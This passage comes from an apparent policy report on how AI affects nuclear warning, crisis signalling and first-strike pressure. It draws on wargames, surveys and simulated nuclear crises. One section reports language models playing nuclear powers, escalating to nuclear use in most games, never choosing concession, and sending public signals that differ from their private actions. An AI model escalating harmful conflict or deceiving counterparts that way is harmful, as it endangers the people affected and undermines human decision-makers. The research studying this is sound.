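Officers who let software compare satellite and radar data may, after a few years, lose the skill to do it quickly themselves. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* defines automation bias to include handing too many mental tasks to a machine. Among people given AI advice in the Horowitz and Kahn survey, each extra aircraft they had identified correctly in practice made them about one percentage point less likely to change an answer later. The effect is small, and the survey did not follow anyone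 for long enough to measure lost skill, but the result fits the idea that people rely more on a machine when they doubt their own ability.

Lost skill matters more when time is short. In Blair's timeline, warning crews have about three minutes between detecting a launch and reporting how confident they are. If a practised crew needed two minutes to check an AI alarm against the raw data and an unpractised crew needed four, only the practised crew could finish in time. The unpractised crew would have to accept the software's answer, reject it, or report that it did not know. Officers need permission to report that they do not know, and leaders need to have practised receiving that report.

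Defense One (2026) quotes researchers who worry that shorter times between detecting a target and firing at it might lead officers "to delegate decision-making authority" to AI. In the Horowitz and Kahn survey, harder rounds, which had more hidden aircraft and less time, raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points with AI advice and by 4 points with human advice. People thus became more willing to accept advice from either source, but the survey cannot separate the effect of having less time from that of the harder pictures.

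One easy safeguard would be to make officers record their own assessment before they see the AI's. This would keep them in practice and give their superiors a record of who was right when people and software disagreed. It would take perhaps 20 or 30 of the crew's 180 seconds. Regular shifts without the AI would preserve more skill, provided the old displays still worked and the software kept running in the background for comparison.

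Officers can judge conflicting warnings only if they see the conflict. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which AI sorts information so early that some options never reach a commander. If a warning program deleted the old sensor's faint tracks, even officers skilled at judging conflicting warnings would see only agreement.

### Exercises with officials and engineers

In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a Washington think tank, ran several exercises that brought officials together with people from AI companies. The one closest to this subject, on 10 April, had more than 60 participants. The institute's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) lists current and former military leaders among them, along with staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir.

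The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise booklet *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) gave groups four scenarios set about five years ahead. In the first, governments had agreed rules for AI in nuclear systems. In the second, they were racing without any rules. In the third, nuclear forces still ran on legacy hardware under human control, although AI might have gradually come into use for tasks such as filtering intelligence. In the fourth, the United States and China were cautious, while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea had quickly adopted AI systems that produced false alarms. The groups discussed how AI would affect detection and response times, and the risks of false positives and overreliance.

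The designers wrote the near-misses into these scenarios, so they are not evidence that AI causes near-misses. Participants discussed conflicting warnings but did not have to judge live ones under time pressure, so the exercise produced no error rates. The reactions of people who know the real systems are more informative. Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, said afterwards that nuclear command operators were reluctant to build in powerful new tools because they distrusted the tools and doubted the quality of the data. This fits the aversion researchers found in Israeli personnel. Reiner still expected AI to gradually enter many nuclear command systems, so operators may end up with tools they do not trust.

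Two days earlier, the institute had run a crisis simulation at a symposium in Washington. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the scenario, a possible loss of control over an AI system at a leading laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. Participants played American agencies and foreign governments, and had to act on incomplete intelligence under time pressure. One of them said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The scenario did not involve missile warning, but verifying doubtful information across several organisations is also a large part of judging missile warnings.

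In an exercise in the Rocky Mountains that July, the organisers pushed AI tools deeper into the decisions. Industry participants expected the former officials to understand the tools and use them decisively, but the officials replied that industry had the experts, and that the tools were untrustworthy and unfamiliar. Reiner's account, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report*, is one organiser's impression of a single event, and the report is partly a fundraising document. Still, the account suggests a failure that experiments on individuals cannot detect. When an old and a new system disagree, the officer may wait for the engineer to explain the software while the engineer waits for the officer to judge the threat. A written rule on who decides, practised beforehand, would be an inexpensive safeguard.

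The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that much more testing was needed. *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2*, its December 2025 announcement of further work, called for wargames designed to test decision-support tools under stress. It also found that no existing framework could credibly certify AI in military systems, let alone in nuclear command.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

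Researchers can run far more games if AI models replace the players. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), from King's College London, is the best-known study of this kind. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, acted as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. Only the affected model received this information, so its opponent had to interpret the result without it.

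At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times. A model chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

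Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline, in which it escalated much further. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one test may be aggressive in another. But the evidence comes from only 12 games, and Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain some of the difference.

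The accidents are the closest match to a false warning. At least one happened in 86 percent of games, and opponents could not tell them from deliberate moves. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, yet predicted only a nuclear threat. Payne presents this as a failure to act on a danger the model had identified. But GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini's forecast was closer to its rival's choice than to what happened, and reading the rival better would not have predicted the accident.

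Commentators soon drew much broader conclusions. Nazir and Imtiaz wrote that the research "proved" that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons. Others have used such simulations to study governments. In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, Keay and Peters (2026) report AI simulations that followed a US–China war exercise at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, and argue for a stronger American nuclear posture in the region.

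Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that these games provide data about language models, not about the people who would make the decisions. Wargames are useful largely because human players bring professional habits, fears and rivalries, and can explain their choices afterwards. Models learn from published writing, which contains many theories about threats and resolve but much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely enter the training data.

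This objection is convincing when applied to human leaders, and Payne agrees that researchers must compare the models with known patterns of human reasoning. Some existing comparisons suggest that models and people behave differently. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The design of Payne's games may have widened this gap, because some prompts included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again, and the models quoted this as a reason to escalate.

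Games with experienced players have produced less dramatic results. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations from early 2023 whose players had at least ten years of national-security experience. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, and this had no observable effect on their strategy. These players did not have to judge conflicting sensors either, so the result is weak evidence of how a warning crew would respond to them.

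If staff began asking language models why two warnings disagreed, the models' behaviour would matter directly. Researchers could test how a model's advice affects judgement by giving experienced officers an old display, a new one and a language model as adviser. In some runs the old sensor would be wrong, in some the new one, and in some both would make the same mistake. The most useful result would be how often the model's advice led officers to change a correct judgement to a wrong one, compared with how often it did the reverse.

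## Can each side read the other's signals?

Sensors can help establish whether missiles are coming, but much of a nuclear crisis concerns intentions, which sensors cannot detect. Governments show their intentions, or pretend to, through what they say and what they do with their forces. For example, a government may move bombers to show that it will defend an ally, or send them home to show that it wants the crisis to end.

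A signal works only if the rival receives it and interprets it as the sender intended (Sacks, 2023, *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*). While old and AI-enabled systems are both in use, the reader may be a person, a program, or a person who sees only what a program has selected. Here, a program "reads" a signal only in the sense that it classifies an event or uses it to make a forecast.

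### The condition inside a threat

Words alone rarely persuade rivals, so governments look for signals that a bluffer would be reluctant to send. Sacks describes two methods that the political scientist James Fearon identified. Leaders can stake their public reputation on a promise ("tying hands"), or they can pay in advance by sending forces abroad ("sinking costs"). In 1961 the United States sent an Army brigade to West Berlin, where invading Soviet forces would have had to fight American troops.

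A threat also needs a reassurance, because a rival that expects punishment anyway has no reason to comply. A state that threatens to fight if a rival attacks its ally must make clear that it will not fight otherwise. Johnson (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, gives an example of such a reassurance, President Kennedy's public pledge in 1962 not to invade Cuba, which helped to end the missile crisis.

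Nuclear command systems can be signals too. During the Cold War they showed rivals what a government could do and what it intended, according to C4ISRNET's *When machine learning comes to nuclear communication systems* (2020). Even if a state doesn't mean to send a message when it replaces a radar or a command aircraft, it changes something its rival has watched for years.

### Four routes from sender to reader

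People misread each other's signals even when no machines are involved. Johnson points out that a government can alarm an ally by promising to defend it, because the ally may conclude that the danger is worse than it thought. But when people are on both sides, the one reading the signal can at least ask what a move meant. Both sides also know something about fear, pride and bluffing, which helps them guess.

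When a machine interprets a signal sent by humans, the condition attached to that signal can be lost. Suppose a government puts bombers on alert to show that it would defend an ally. It is now more likely to fight if someone attacks the ally, but perhaps no more likely to start a war. A program that reports a single figure for the chance of an attack cannot show that condition, so its user may see only that the danger has risen. Johnson worries that a program designed to seek tactical advantage could treat a show of resolve as the start of an attack. Signals that combine firmness with an offer to back down would be the hardest to classify.

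CSIS, a Washington think tank, predicts the opposite, that a program trained on the historical record would typically err by missing a warning. Wars and serious crises are rare, so such a program would usually predict that an unusual troop movement will lead to nothing. Both predictions could be right about different programs, since training on simulated wars would include far more examples of attacks than training on history.

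In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials gave it selective data that mostly confirmed what they already believed about American aggression. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Historians still disagree about how serious the scare was. VRYAN did not use machine learning in the modern sense, but it shows how users can mistake a program's output for independent evidence when it reflects their own fears.

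People reading a move chosen by a machine may look for a message where there is none. If a government sends a ship to an odd place because a program scored that option highly, the rival's analysts will still try to work out what the government meant. The government may be unable to tell them. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that even the engineers who build a generative AI model struggle to trace how it reached a particular output. A leader on a hotline could then truthfully say that no threat was intended but be unable to explain why the ship was sent.

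Programs that respond to each other's signals could create a loop. One country's program detects extra surveillance flights and recommends a higher alert, then the rival's program detects the higher alert and recommends more flights. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes before it recovered. In a nuclear crisis, people would still have to approve each step, which should slow the loop unless automation bias led them to defer to the programs. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an agreement, based partly on the original Incidents at Sea Agreement, to make accidents involving AI-enabled systems less likely to lead to escalation.

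AI could also improve communication. Lonergan points out that deterrence is more likely to fail when governments know little about each other, so programs that draw accurate conclusions from more data would help. But she thinks autonomy could either help or hurt. Handing decisions to a machine may make a threat more believable but reassurance less so, because the rival can't be sure that anyone can call the machine off.

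### An example: dispersed bombers and a silent radar

Suppose Country A wants to warn Country B not to attack A's ally. A moves its bombers from two large bases to a dozen airfields, where B would find it harder to destroy them all at once. In the same week, engineers switch off one of A's warning radars to replace it. They scheduled the work a year ago, and it has nothing to do with the crisis.

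B's officials initially thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that A was preparing to attack. Suppose a country preparing to attack would disperse its bombers 80 percent of the time, and a country in a similar crisis with no such plan would do so 8 percent of the time. Seeing the bombers disperse then multiplies the odds of an attack by ten, raising the chance to about 1 percent.

If B has a legacy system, its analysts examine satellite photographs and intercepted radio traffic by hand. They may notice the bombers but not the radar, and arrive at 1 percent. Or they may miss the bombers for a day because they are looking elsewhere. A would then see no reaction. It might assume that B was ignoring the warning and send a stronger one.

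An AI forecasting tool that combines hundreds of indicators would be more likely to register both events. Suppose that in its training data, most of it simulated, a radar stopped its normal transmissions before 20 percent of attacks but on only 1 percent of other occasions. The radar's silence would then multiply the tool's estimated odds of an attack by another factor of 20.

| How B reads the events | What B registers | Estimated chance that A is preparing an attack |
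|---|---|---|
| Legacy system, bombers missed | Nothing unusual | 0.1% |
| Legacy system, bombers noticed | Dispersal | 1% |
| AI tool without the maintenance schedule | Dispersal and silent radar | 17% |
| AI tool with the maintenance schedule | Dispersal; radar explained | 1% |

The figures are invented, but they show how the AI tool could detect more than the analysts did and still interpret the signals less accurately. Its arithmetic was correct, but it had no record of the planned work, which would have silenced the radar whether or not A was preparing to attack.

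The tool may also have treated two related events as independent. With a radar switched off, A would have less warning of an attack on its bases, and a cautious commander might disperse the bombers for that reason alone. An analyst who knew about the radar might think of this explanation, but the tool would account for it only if its developers had built in the connection or its training data had included enough similar cases.

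The meaning of A's signal could also change without A knowing. If A practised dispersing its bombers so often that countries with no plan to attack did so 40 percent of the time in the tool's data, then after the next round of retraining, a dispersal would only double the tool's estimate of the odds of an attack. The same warning would carry a fifth of its previous weight.

To choose a good signal, A would need to know whether B's tool monitors radar transmissions, which past events it was trained on, and when its developers last updated it. A would also need to know whether B's leaders see the bombers and the radar separately or only the 17 percent figure, and whether any particular score triggers an alert. B would keep most of this secret, partly because the same information would help A deceive the tool.

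Advance notice of the radar work would help only if somebody entered it into the AI tool. In an old command post, an officer could write the dates on a board. With the tool, B's diplomats might know about the work while the forecast stayed at 17 percent because nobody had entered the dates.

### RAND's wargame of 2020

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, describes the best-known game about signalling with autonomous weapons. The game was set in a future in which China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. The report's lead author, Yuna Wong, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

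A December 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan recounts the moves. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the central AI system supporting China's commanders. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. This is the only point in the published account where old equipment clearly made a difference.

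Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to operate fully autonomously. China only watched the exercise.

RAND reports that players in its wargame changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. This works like tying hands, since a commander who has handed over the decision cannot lose their nerve. But a rival cannot see a computer setting the way it could see a brigade in Berlin, so it has to take the sender's word or wait until the weapon fires. It is hard to tell whether the signal worked in the game. China did not attack the ships at that stage, but it may not have planned to, and missile defences could not have stopped its next move.

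Sacks analyses a similar case, in which a country enforces a naval blockade with autonomous weapons and tells an approaching rival that they will attack anything that comes too close. If the weapons are reliable and the rival believes the message, both sides know how close a ship can come before it is attacked, which Sacks considers the most stable outcome. If the weapons are unreliable but the rival believes the message, the blockade is a successful bluff. If the weapons are reliable but the message doesn't get through, only the rival is uncertain. If the weapons are unreliable and the message doesn't get through, neither side knows what will happen when a ship comes too close. A country that has just connected new software to old weapons might not know how reliable they are, and could be bluffing without realising it.

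China's next move in the RAND game was a limited blockade of Japan. Its AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one port. The bewildered American players saw no point in it, and the blockade failed. China then used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an unmanned cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt Chinese submarines, China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft, and they responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine.

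These were the first deaths in the game, and Wong said they "really raised the temperature". China launched a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China then declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa account suggests that misunderstanding also contributed. The American players could not tell what the one-ship blockade meant, and attacks on unmanned ships and aircraft may have seemed low-risk because nobody died. In that account, Japan and the United States decided to sink the submarine because they had come to see China's behaviour as unacceptable, rather than because a machine acted too fast for them.

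RAND thinks escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces at risk are unmanned. In its wargame, Japan and the United States mostly fought this way, while China did roughly the opposite, letting AI make many of the decisions and using a crewed submarine. The American and Japanese approach was more cautious, but it let China decide when to escalate. RAND also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones, so a country that replaces crews with drones to make a crisis safer may weaken its own warnings.

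RAND's game was a single exploratory exercise about a conventional war, and other players might have made different choices. Neither China nor the United States had deployed such systems on a large scale in 2020, so the machines' behaviour in the game was partly guesswork. The published summaries describe no nuclear warning system, old or new. RAND found that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate, but this is best treated as a hypothesis. The finding also predates today's language models, which can discuss diplomatic signals at length but might not interpret them correctly in a crisis.

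### The CSIS experiment of 2023

CSIS designed its two crisis games as a randomised trial. The 29 experienced players advised a fictional country, Green, whose rival, Purple, had a maritime dispute with Green's ally, Orange. Green and Purple both had a nuclear second-strike capability.

The organisers randomly assigned players to two groups, whose briefings differed only in the intelligence about Purple's AI. One group knew the extent of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how it used it in its decisions. Purple's moves followed a script that became more aggressive in each round, whatever the players did.

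In the first round, each player chose three responses to the crisis from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, each rated from 1 (the mildest) to 6. In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers and as many as 20 of Orange's personnel. In the third, Purple launched conventional strikes on both countries, hit Green's intelligence satellites and early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

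| Result | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest signals (level 1), first round | 10 | 4 |
| Mid-level signals (level 3), first round | 14 (36% of responses) | 23 (60% of responses) |
| Perceived risk of nuclear escalation | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Military response in the third round | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional response |

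The average strength of the first-round responses did not differ significantly between the groups, but the pattern of responses seemed to differ. Players who knew about Purple's AI expected it to detect weak signals, so they could send mild ones. Players who did not know favoured mid-level signals to test Purple's capabilities and resolve. Country A faces a similar problem in the bomber example. A mild signal may be enough for a rival with a sensitive AI tool, while a rival with a legacy system may need a more obvious one. A sender that doesn't know which system its rival has may choose a signal of intermediate strength.

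The percentages are shares of responses, not of players, and the counts imply fewer than 80 responses. If every response were independent, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 36 and 60 percent about three times in 100. But each player gave several responses and discussed the crisis with others, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. CSIS also compared several levels of signal, and one of them could easily stand out by chance.

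Both groups worried about how Purple's software would interpret their moves. They wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region. Players in the informed group recognised that Purple's AI-assisted warning system might be unable to tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. They expected direct talks with Purple's leaders to reduce this risk. The uninformed group also used more diplomacy, hoping to learn what the AI could do.

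In the second and third rounds, players rated the risk that their own response would trigger nuclear escalation, and the groups' ratings did not differ significantly in either round. The clearest difference, which was statistically significant, was in how they responded to the large conventional strikes. The informed group chose limited strikes, and some players said they were signalling to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders, to preserve a way out. The uninformed group argued for "escalating to de-escalate" and chose a stronger but still conventional response.

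When choosing targets, informed players discussed attacking or confusing the systems that supported Purple's decisions, to slow the crisis down. Uninformed players preferred to hit weapons, partly because a physical strike was a visible signal. Some of them also feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its programs working from outdated information and giving even worse advice. However, the two groups' overall choices of target did not differ significantly.

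CSIS's conclusion that AI "does not pose risks on its own" is stronger than this experiment can support. If the groups were about equal in size, a test with 29 players would detect a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation) only about one time in four. Both groups also faced a rival, Purple, that had AI, so the experiment can't show how players would have behaved if Purple had none. CSIS acknowledges the small sample and recommends adding more players from outside the United States and a group whose rival has no AI.

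The finding about stronger responses may have another problem. CSIS describes the informed group's condition as one in which AI capabilities were "known and balanced". If those players learned that the two sides were evenly matched, they may have been more restrained because that reassured them, rather than because they knew the other side's capabilities.

The experiment bears indirectly on the transition period, because it tested what people knew about a rival's AI, not what happens when old and new systems work together. If Purple were halfway through replacing its systems, its officials might struggle to describe how much AI they used, and Green would probably be in the same position as the uninformed group.

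### Threats that a machine would carry out

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the most extreme form of machine-to-human signalling in experiments on an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament in October 2024.

Everyone first read a version in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, then one with an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one form of this threat, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Each member of the public read one form, while the MPs read both in random order.

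The public took explicit threats more seriously than a vague warning. In the first survey, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the vague warning, compared with 56 percent for the explicit threats. Support for using missiles and aircraft anyway fell from 54 percent with the vague warning to 45 percent with the explicit threats.

The effect of automation was less consistent:

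| Automated threat compared with a human-controlled one | Public, 2023 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both cases) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | No significant difference |

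The second public survey omitted the first survey's statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible than the human-controlled one, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant. Part of the effect in the first survey may therefore have come from the strong wording.

The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They thought the automated threat was no more likely to end in nuclear use, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less confident in their estimates for a machine that nobody can bargain with, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that MPs might find it easier to justify to voters why they backed down if they could point to an unprecedented automated system.

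The experiment removed one of the main obstacles to signalling, because participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. A real government might have only Putin's word and some ambiguous evidence. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt about whether the system is on could weaken the threat, and leave the question to future research.

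The scenario also left out how people would signal to the machine. If NATO chose to comply, it would still need confidence that Russia's sensors could tell a strike aircraft from a transport or surveillance plane. The public's greater fear of accidents suggests that many people doubted this kind of ability. Combining new launch software with older radars would give them more reason for doubt, but no version of the survey specified the age of the Russian equipment.

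The study was published in January 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), by Schwartz and Horowitz, returned that August to the argument that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their work shows why a government might be tempted to automate a threat. The drawback is that explicit threats of either type made the public more willing to raise defence spending and led it to see Russia as more dangerous.

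### Where the studies conflict, and how to test them

RAND's game ended in inadvertent escalation, CSIS found no significant difference in perceived nuclear risk, and Schwartz and Horowitz found that automated threats could make people back down. The studies measured different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to. RAND's game had two sides that could misunderstand each other. In the CSIS games, Purple followed a script, so it could not misread the players' signals. Schwartz and Horowitz asked how people would react to a single threat with a clear meaning.

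The studies disagree mainly about how uncertainty affects people's responses. CSIS players who knew less about the rival's AI responded more forcefully, but Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that uncertainty about a machine made MPs more cautious. Both could be true if people probe a rival whose AI only gives advice, to learn more about it, but avoid provoking an AI that can launch a nuclear weapon. The scenarios also differed, since Purple had already struck Green when the CSIS groups diverged, whereas Russia had not yet attacked Britain in the MPs' scenario.

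Researchers could separate these explanations by giving every player the same crisis and randomly varying whether the rival's AI can launch weapons or only advise, and whether players know how it works. If uncertainty generally makes people cautious, players who don't know how the AI works should respond more mildly in both cases. If it generally makes them probe, they should respond more forcefully in both. If the effect of uncertainty depends on the AI's role, players who don't know how it works should respond more forcefully to an AI that only advises and more mildly to one that can launch.

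Testing whether mixing old and new systems makes signals harder to read would require a different experiment. One team, the senders, would receive a secret intention, such as warning a rival, reassuring it or preparing to attack, and choose military and diplomatic moves to match. Another team, the readers, would try to work out the intention using old displays, an AI forecasting tool or both. In some rounds a radar would be offline for replacement, and only some of the readers would know why. Researchers would record how often the readers were right, and whether their mistakes made the senders seem more or less dangerous than they were.

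Researchers could also have a program interpret the moves alone in some rounds of the wargame. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) made a similar comparison between experts and language models. The senders should predict each time how the other side will read their signal, since a sender who knows that a signal is unclear can at least follow it with a phone call.

Such an experiment would need many more readings than the CSIS games produced. If one type of reader correctly identified 70 percent of intentions and another 50 percent, researchers would need about 93 independent readings from each type to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Comparing old displays, an AI tool and a combination of the two would take about 280 readings in total. If each team read several signals, the total would have to be higher, because a team's readings would not be fully independent.

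## Does uneven modernisation create pressure to strike first?

Leaders who are unsure what a rival's move means can usually wait or ask. Waiting is much harder if they think an attack is coming and doubt that they could retaliate afterwards. Uneven modernisation could create that doubt, for example when a government has switched off part of its command network to replace it. Its rival may also see an advantage that will disappear when the work is finished.

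Most published versions of this argument are about better weapons and sensors, with little on half-finished upgrades, so applying them to the transition period is partly an inference.

### Preventive war, pre-emption and looser control

In a preventive war, leaders attack because they expect to be weaker later, though they see no sign that the enemy is about to strike. A government might, for example, attack before its rival's new silos were ready. In pre-emption, leaders attack because they believe the enemy is about to attack them. A government loosens control, without attacking, when it lets more people launch its weapons or removes steps before a launch so that its forces could respond even if its leaders were dead.

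A modernisation schedule is most relevant to preventive war, because it suggests when a rival's advantage will end. But a slow programme gives the rival little reason to hurry. If the United States keeps Minuteman until 2050, any advantage a rival gains from the overlap of old and new systems will last for decades. A week-long command post outage creates more urgency, but a rival would have to learn of it in time and have its forces ready.

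A newer version of the preventive-war argument concerns AI itself. Lonergan cites the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argue that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could open windows for a disarming strike. She points out that a government may have no reliable sign that its rival is close to such a breakthrough, in which case its leaders could not tell when the window was closing.

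### A simple model of the decision

Let C1 be the loss from striking first, including damage from retaliation, and let C2 be the loss from being struck first. Suppose a leader believes the enemy will attack with probability *p*. Striking first leads to a certain loss of C1. Waiting leads to a loss of C2 if the enemy attacks and no loss otherwise, so the expected loss from waiting is *p* × C2. Striking first therefore looks less harmful when *p* is greater than C1/C2.

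If C1 is 80 and C2 is 100, the leader strikes only if an attack seems more than 80 percent likely. Suppose C2 is 100 if launch orders could still reach the forces after an attack, but 220 if they could not, because the enemy could then keep attacking or dictate terms. If an upgrade gives the network a 50 percent chance of failing under attack, C2 rises to 160, the average of the two values, and the threshold falls to 50 percent.

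The rival's threshold may fall too. If the rival expects weaker retaliation, its own C1 might drop from 80 to 60. With its C2 still at 100, it would strike if it put the chance of being attacked above 60 percent. The first leader may realise this and raise *p*.

But a weak command network also makes a first strike harder to carry out, since destroying hundreds of targets at once takes more coordination than simple retaliation. If this difficulty raised the weaker state's C1 from 80 to 128, its threshold would return to 80 percent. In the model, the upgrade adds pressure to strike only if it raises C2 by a larger proportion than C1.

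The model leaves out most of what leaders do in a crisis. It includes only two choices, but real leaders could also put forces on alert, launch on warning or telephone the rival. It treats *p* as fixed, though a leader's own preparations may frighten the rival into attacking. Waiting a day might bring better information, and nobody can reliably estimate the losses. The model also omits the dispute that caused the crisis. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* argues that changes in doctrine and technology are adding to nuclear risk, but that politics would almost certainly be the main factor pushing two nuclear-armed states towards war.

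### Why a threat need not work to cause fear

In 2017 RAND held three workshops on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. Drawing on them, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) argues that a system for tracking enemy missiles can be destabilising merely because rivals believe it works. A system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does, because neither side could be sure what it would achieve.

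Geist and Lohn's main example was the hunt for road-mobile missile launchers. A launcher can drive away while a weapon is in flight, even if the attacker knew exactly where it was at the moment of firing. They estimated that destroying one launcher with high confidence would take three 475-kiloton warheads from a submarine whose missiles needed ten minutes to arrive, or five 100-kiloton warheads. At those rates, 100 launchers would require 300 to 500 warheads. One or two nuclear cruise missiles might be enough for each launcher if the attacker fired from close by, and even conventional weapons might work from closer still.

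An attacker that moved its weapons this close would have "windows of vulnerability" lasting only minutes, and would feel pressure to use them. The defender might see the weapons gathering and fire its own missiles before it lost them. Geist and Lohn suggest a verifiable agreement to keep such weapons a certain distance away, which inspectors could check far more easily than they could check software.

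The workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI created a new capability, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely. If they are right, some of the danger should fade as people learn what the system can do. But this argument applies to any new capability, whether or not old equipment remains in service alongside it.

In *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (2019), the political scientist Daryl Press worries more about command posts than missiles. He estimates that even the United States has only a few dozen critical points in its command network, compared with hundreds of targets directly associated with its missiles, submarines and bombers. Without destroying the whole network, an attacker could delay launch orders long enough for other weapons to reach the missiles. Leaders might therefore interpret limited damage to their command system as the start of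 a disarming attack.

Press thinks the danger is greatest for weaker nuclear powers. American air campaigns usually begin with strikes on radars, communications and leaders, and many of these facilities may also serve an enemy's nuclear forces. Pakistan, North Korea and Russia rely on nuclear weapons to offset stronger conventional forces. To use a few weapons and then negotiate, their leaders would need to follow the battle, know which weapons had survived and send them new plans. That takes a much better network than a single retaliatory strike, so even modest damage to the network could alarm these leaders. Press thinks a major conventional war in Korea would probably turn nuclear.

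On this account, the gap between rich and poor states matters more than when either finishes an upgrade. A government could finish modernising on schedule and still frighten a rival that had modernised less.

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) adds that modernisation can make a state more vulnerable as well as more capable. A military that depends on digital information has a reason to strike before it loses that information, and its enemy has a reason to cut off access early. International-relations scholars call this the capability/vulnerability paradox. Johnson also draws on prospect theory, which holds that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Leaders who feared losing their deterrent might therefore strike first at a lower probability of enemy attack than the simple model suggests.

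Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. Beijing could therefore react to a gap that is smaller than it thinks. But Johnson leaves open the two questions that matter most to a theory of uneven modernisation: whether states with advanced AI would treat less advanced nuclear rivals differently, and whether unequal adoption would cause more misjudgements.

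Better technology could also calm the weaker side. Johnson suggests that AI-assisted warning might help China tell conventional weapons from nuclear ones in an incoming attack. Elsa Kania likewise concluded in a 2019 paper, summarised by the Institute for Security and Technology, that new technology could improve stability by giving China confidence in its command network, though complex and untested systems could also create new risks.

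### AI that hides missiles

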